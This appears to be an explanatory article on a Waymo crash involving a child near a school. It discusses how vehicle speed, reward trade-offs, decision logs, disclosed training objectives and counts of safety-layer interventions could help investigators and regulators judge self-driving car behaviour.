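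If these figures are right, the car's perception and braking were good. But 17 mph may still have been too fast for a street with a hidden gap between vehicles, other children nearby and a crossing guard. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools at the start and end of the day, including whether they obey speed limits.

A rough calculation shows how much the speed mattered. Over a fixed distance, steady braking reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount, here at least

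17² − 6² = 253

The square root of 253 is about 15.9, so a car that started braking at the same place from just under 16 mph would have stopped before it reached her. Driving at 15.5 mph instead of 17 would have added about two and a half seconds to a 200-metre stretch of road. (Waymo's speeds are approximate, and the girl was also moving, so the exact threshold is uncertain.)

The crash doesn't prove that the car's objective was wrong, because any collision looks easy to avoid in hindsight, and on most trips no child runs out. The right speed depends on how often children run out and how much delay is acceptable to prevent a collision. A reward has to set this kind of trade-off, but Waymo's public statement about the crash covers the braking and not how the car chose its speed.

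### Records that would answer the question

Investigators could learn much more from a log of the actions the car considered just before each incident, with the estimated risk to each person and the score of each action. In the school-bus case, if moving off scored higher than staying still, the fault would probably be in the reward or the predictions behind it, whereas if staying still scored higher, the fault would probably be in the training or in another component that overruled the network.

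Written explanations like Alpamayo's cannot replace these logs. The part of the model that plans the path uses the camera images and the car's recent movements as well as the explanation, so something missing from the explanation could affect the path.

Researchers need records of ordinary encounters, not just crashes, to find out how self-driving cars divide risk among road users. A fleet that has injured nine cyclists has probably passed hundreds of thousands of them. If companies recorded the car's speed, its distance from the cyclist, the space available and the risk to oncoming traffic for each pass, researchers could check whether the cars consistently gave cyclists less protection than passengers.

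They would also need the full training objective, including every reward term and its weight, and a description of the imitation data. A weight means little on its own, as the audit of published rewards found, so a company that disclosed only its collision penalty would reveal almost nothing. Companies may regard the full objective as a trade secret, but a regulator could inspect it in confidence.

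All of this evidence would still describe the combined system. To test reward optimisation alone, researchers would have to rerun recorded drives in a simulator without the validation layer or remote staff, using a network trained only by reward. Counting the layer's interventions would be a simpler start. If a network proposes ten paths a second and the layer rejects one in 10,000 as dangerous, the network proposes a dangerous path about every 17 minutes. A very low crash rate would then depend heavily on the layer, and a car without it might not be fit for the road.
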